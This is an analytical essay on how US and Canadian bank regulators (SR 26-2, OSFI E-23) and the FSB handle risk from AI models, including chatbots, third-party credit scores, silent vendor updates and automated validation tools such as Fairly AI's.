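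Suppose at first that the chatbot only answers general questions about fees. SR 26-2 does not cover it, so a US bank decides which of its other controls apply. If the OCC supervises the bank, an examiner may ask whether the bank has documented what the chatbot should and should not do, which data it can reach, and when a person must take over. A Canadian bank is in a similar position for now, because the current E-23 covers only quantitative estimates. From May 2027 it will have to treat the chatbot as a model and give it a risk rating. That rating could reasonably be low, in which case the checks would be light.

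The bank then lets the chatbot look up customers' accounts and refund fees. In the United States, the security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, apply to the customer data the chatbot handles, whether or not the chatbot counts as a model. Being able to issue refunds would also raise its risk under the OCC's framework. The bank could require an employee to approve each refund first, which the OCC calls a human in the loop, or have an employee who can step in monitor the refunds, known as a human on the loop. Prior approval is safer, but the bank would lose much of the time it hoped to save. In Canada, the same change would be a good reason to raise the chatbot's risk rating and repeat some of the validation.

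Finally, the bank uses the system to sort loan applications, and its output influences who gets turned down. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* discusses a similar case. Under Regulation B, a US rule on fair lending, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision, however complex its software is. A language model can produce a convincing explanation, but it may not describe what drove the output. The bank would have to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones, which is close to what validators do with a conventional credit model. In this case, US law would require much of the work that the guidance leaves out.

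### Which approach is better

The US agencies' reason for waiting has some merit. They would have had to describe good validation for systems that may look very different in two years, and banks might have kept following that description after it became outdated. Regulatory Council adds a practical point in their favour, arguing that putting a simple drafting assistant through a process designed for quantitative models "produces paperwork, not assurance".

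This is a better argument for light checks on low-risk systems than for excluding all of them. The April guidance already allows banks to do very little about immaterial models, so the agencies could have treated a drafting assistant the same way. Novelty is also an awkward reason for exclusion, because banks usually understand new and fast-changing systems poorly and ought to examine them more closely. An article in American Banker, a trade newspaper, complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many questions about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves.

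Others think the existing tools are good enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can already use some of them to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The chatbot example partly supports this, since privacy and lending laws apply to it without new guidance. But those laws deal with particular harms and do not require anyone to check whether the chatbot gives correct answers about card fees.

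The greater danger in the US approach is that nobody takes responsibility for a system. Regulatory Council describes a tool that the model risk team has marked as out of scope, while the staff who manage operational risk and suppliers have no record of it either. This should happen less often under E-23, because the bank has to identify its models and the definition of a model is broad. But Canadian institutions will have to sort through many tools, including trivial ones, and OSFI's broad definition does not by itself give them a way to judge a chatbot's answers. On balance, OSFI has the better starting point, provided that institutions use the risk ratings to keep the work in proportion. The guideline is not yet in force, so it is not known whether they will.

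Fairly AI's position is closer to the Canadian approach, but its white paper predates banks' wide use of generative AI and concerns machine learning models of the kind that SR 26-2 still covers. The US exclusion of generative AI therefore does not contradict the paper's main argument. The company, now called Asenion, says its platform covers predictive, generative and agentic systems, which suggests that it sees a market for managing all three together. Neither Lee-Madan nor the company appears to have commented publicly on the US exclusion.

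## Checking vendors' models and automating the checks

Suppose the bank buys its loan score instead of building one. It sends each applicant's details to a vendor, whose software returns a probability of default. This is a third-party model, one supplied by an outside company, and the bank often cannot inspect how it works. The bank still has to validate the model, but the formula it needs to examine is the vendor's product. In its white paper, Fairly AI calls this the "black box validation paradox" and says vendors are reluctant to explain their models because doing so could reveal intellectual property.

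The review of conceptual soundness suffers most, because validators can't judge a design or assumptions they haven't seen. They can still test how the model behaves.

### Testing a model from the outside

The bank can start with its own records. Validators send the vendor details of 20,000 past loans and compare the model's predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. This test may overstate the model's accuracy, since the vendor may have built the model with purchased credit records that include the same loans. Loans newer than the vendor's data give a fairer test, provided the vendor will say when its data end. Both tests leave out everyone the bank turned down, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

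Validators can also build their own simple benchmark model from income, debts and repayment history. If it gives an applicant a 9% chance of default and the vendor's model gives 2%, an analyst should look at the case. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, though, and both can be wrong even when they agree if they rely on the same faulty credit records.

Stress inputs show how the model responds to unusual applicants. Validators might double someone's income, delete a field or enter an extreme debt, and check that the score moves sensibly. They cannot try every combination, because even 30 inputs, each set to high or low, give more than a billion, and a fault may appear in just a few of them.

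Outcomes analysis works as well on a bought model as on any other, but the bank may wait two years for the results. By then the vendor may have replaced the model.

The bank's remaining protections are its contract with the vendor and an exit plan. The contract can require the vendor to disclose the model's limits, allow audits and give notice of changes. The exit plan sets out how the bank would carry on without the vendor, perhaps by using a rival's score or having loan officers decide by hand. In Risk.net's *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, Jeannie Pumphrey, a veteran risk manager, calls both crucial safeguards. Neither helps the bank check whether today's scores are right, and a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms it wants.

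### An update without notice

In January the bank validates the vendor's model and decides to approve applicants whose predicted chance of default is below 5%. In June the vendor installs a new version without telling anyone, and the predicted chance of default falls by a fifth for every applicant. An applicant who would have scored 6% now scores 4.8% and gets a loan.

If 800 of the bank's 10,000 monthly applicants used to score between 5% and 6.25%, the bank now approves them all. If the old predictions were right, about 45 of those 800 will default. The model still ranks applicants in the same order, so a test of ranking wouldn't detect the change. Somebody may notice the extra approvals, but the lending business has little reason to question them. JPMorgan had a similar problem in 2012, when it introduced a new risk model and kept the old limits.

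The new version might also be more accurate, in which case the bank had been turning away good customers. The bank would have to validate the model again to find out, and it won't do that until it knows something has changed.

The population stability index would show the shift in scores, but not whether the applicants or the model had changed. To find out, the bank can keep 1,000 old applications and send them to the vendor every night. The applications stay the same, so any difference in their scores must come from the vendor's side. This works well unless a change affects very few applicants. If an update alters the score of one applicant in 500, a random set of 1,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one such applicant. If it alters one in 5,000, the chance falls to 18%. A chatbot's answers vary anyway, so the bank would have to repeat each question and compare the range of answers.

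Once the bank finds the change, its best protection is a contract that keeps the January version available until validators have checked the new one. Without such a contract, the bank could lower its cut-off, use its own benchmark for a while or send borderline cases to loan officers.

### What regulators ask about vendors

Testing models from the outside is an old idea. In SR 11-7, the US agencies told banks to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested their products. The agencies also recognised that a bank might not see the code and would then have to rely more on benchmarks and on changing the inputs to see how the outputs change.

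The Federal Reserve and OCC kept a separate section on vendor products in SR 26-2. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the section's expectations for validating these products "streamlined". The guidance mainly concerns larger banks, although smaller ones are probably more likely to buy models than build them. It excludes generative AI, which would usually include an AI assistant that a vendor adds to its office software.

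OSFI has gone further in Guideline E-23. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall counts at least five places where the guideline applies to models, or services containing models, from outside suppliers. The consulting firm Protiviti says in *Strengthening decision-making with OSFI's E-23 Model Risk Management Guideline* that institutions should consider the vendor's development environment and model architecture. Vendors are often least willing to discuss these. Another law firm, Torys, warns in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting the guideline calls for. A Canadian bank whose vendor isn't ready by May 2027 may have to restrict the model or find another supplier.

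The most detailed advice comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. When it released the draft, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said it did not intend to set an international standard. The final version contains 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), and the revisions added points on third-party risks.

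In its draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommended contracts that give institutions rights to information, audits and continued service. Several banks could share the cost of one audit. The FSB also recommended "AI cards", standard documents in which a vendor describes a system's data, uses, errors and limits. The cards let vendors keep some information secret, but the FSB acknowledged that they are generally not written for finance and may not explain how to connect a vendor's system safely to a bank's own systems.

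For vendors that won't disclose enough, the FSB suggested compensating controls, such as extra testing, closer human oversight or using the system only for minor tasks at first. It called these controls "sub-optimal" and said an institution may decide not to use a product if they can't bring the risk within the institution's limits. It also described banks that read vendors' release notes to find new AI features, but that wouldn't help with the June update, which came with no notes.

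In its reply to the FSB, UK Finance, a trade body for British banks, said that banks can follow the advice on third parties only if vendors cooperate, and asked the FSB to say so more directly. It also suggested matching expectations to the information that banks can realistically obtain, including about their suppliers' suppliers. Banks have an interest in lighter expectations, but the point is sound, because a rule that binds only the bank relies on the bank's bargaining power with the vendor.

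Many banks may not know where they are using vendors' AI. DataIQ's *AI governance in banking* reports a private discussion in which senior data and AI staff from banks said they had reasonable oversight of the models they built but were much less confident about AI inside purchased software. They said vendors often changed the underlying model or added features with little warning. One participant said Microsoft had made Anthropic's model Claude available in its Copilot assistant without the contractual protections that business customers expect. DataIQ doesn't name the speakers or give figures, so its account doesn't show how many banks have this problem.

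### Software that does the checking

Fairly AI proposes using more software to handle the amount of work involved. The white paper lists six validation tasks as "immediately amenable" to machine learning: reviewing documentation, checking data, making benchmarks, making accuracy tests, making stress tests, and running the tests and analysing the results. It reports no trials of how well software performs any of them.

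Software could read a long model document in minutes and flag an empty section or a loan count that differs between two chapters. It can't verify from the document whether the developers did what they described. For a vendor's model, it might find little except that most of the information is missing.

Software is well suited to checking data, but Fairly AI would also let it repair the data, which is riskier. If self-employed applicants often leave the income box blank and the software fills in the average, the data will look complete, and the validators will lose a sign that the model may not suit these applicants.

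Software can also build a dozen benchmark models in the time an analyst takes to build one, and generate accuracy tests for each group of borrowers. A person still has to decide how much error the bank can accept, which depends on how it uses the score.

Automation probably helps most with stress testing. A computer that scores 10,000 applicants a second could try every combination of 30 inputs with two possible values each in about 30 hours. With 40 inputs it would need three and a half years, so the software has to search selectively, for example by testing cases close to those that have already produced odd results. A vendor's charges may limit the search further. At one cent a score, the 30-input test would cost more than $10 million.

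Automating the tests and their analysis would also help with the June update. A bank that can rerun all its tests overnight can check a new version before it affects many customers. A person should still decide whether a failed test is a reason to stop lending.

### Using one model to test another

The white paper also describes a few financial institutions that use machine learning models to validate other models. Fairly AI calls this "a clever way to circumvent the black box validation conundrum" and gives the example of adversarial models that look for bias.

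One way to do this is to train a second model to guess which of two groups an applicant belongs to from the loan score alone. If the groups are the same size, random guesses would be right half the time. If the second model is right 65% of the time on new applicants, the scores must contain information about group membership. The bank would then have to find out why, because the cause could be real differences in income or an unfair pattern in the data. A result near 50% is reassuring only if the second model was good enough to find a pattern.

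Developers can use the same idea to reduce bias by penalising the loan model during training whenever the second model predicts correctly. A bank can't do this to a vendor's model because it doesn't control the training, but it can detect the problem and complain to the vendor. The method gives validators a better external test without showing them how the vendor's model works.

### Whether automation solves the problem

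The case for automation is strongest where staff are scarce. A bank with 400 models and ten validators, each needing six weeks per model, would finish about 80 validations a year, so a full round would take five years. Software that halved the time per model would cut this to two and a half. It would also apply the same tests to every model, whereas two people may check different things. The FSB accepted in its draft that some monitoring may need to be continuous or done by AI, though it said institutions and individuals remain accountable.

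However, a consistent tool also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a human reviewer and a software tool each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If the software misses half of the faults that the reviewer misses, 5% do. Such overlap is likely when a checking tool was trained on the same kind of data as the model it checks, or when reviewers trust the tool and look only where it flags a problem.

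The bank also has to validate the tool. Under E-23's broad definition, a machine learning system that uses test data to assess models would probably count as a model itself. If the bank bought the tool, it is a third-party model, and its vendor may not want to explain how it works either. The bank would need notice of updates and an exit plan for it too. If many banks bought the same tool, their checks would tend to miss the same problems.

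The bank can test a checking tool more easily than a loan score, so the idea is not circular. Validators can plant 50 known faults in a model and count how many the software finds. If it finds 45, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. This test is limited because validators can plant only the faults they have thought of.

The bankers in DataIQ's discussion favoured automating administration but not judgment. One said "we're not automating the decisioning around risk". They also reported better returns from simple tools, such as approval workflows and central registers of AI systems, than from sophisticated AI governance software. Their views suggest a stronger case for the part of Fairly AI's product that organises policies and records than for the white paper's more ambitious plans.

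Fairly AI also expects automation to reduce the number of people who develop and validate models. That is in tension with the principle of effective challenge, because a bank that dismissed its validators might have nobody left who could tell when the software was wrong. A bank would gain from the software if it used the time saved to ask harder questions.

### The "up to 45%" claim

On this subject, Lee-Madan herself claims that companies using Asenion can get "up to 45%" more AI models into production. In Benhamou Global Ventures' repost of the launch announcement, a footnote to the figure reads "Gartner study for GenAI governance". The footnote gives no title, date or link, and the announcement doesn't say which companies Gartner, a research and advisory firm, studied or what it compared them with.

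If 40 of a bank's 100 proposed models now reach production, a 45% increase would raise that number to 58. "Up to" makes this a maximum, so a client that gained nothing would still be consistent with the claim.

The figure also doesn't measure safety. Suppose two of the original 40 models had serious faults. The bank would report the same 45% increase whether the software helped developers fix problems early and all 58 models were sound, or it only made approval easier and six of the 58 were faulty.

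It is also unclear whether the figure describes Asenion's product. The footnote refers to generative AI governance in general, while the platform also covers predictive models. The announcement marked the launch of the combined company, so the study is unlikely to have measured the combined platform. The OECD's *Fairly AI Oversight and Risk Management Platform*, an entry in its online catalogue of AI tools, lists no use cases for the earlier product, but this is weak evidence because the OECD relies on users to submit use cases and does not vet the tools.

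Lee-Madan benefits commercially if customers believe the figure, which is a good reason to ask for the study. Her claim is still plausible for a company whose projects stall because nobody has documented them, and it fits her earlier statement that Fairly AI wanted to speed up the safe adoption of AI. To judge whether that adoption is safe, a bank would need to know how many serious faults the platform had found in clients' models and how many it had missed.
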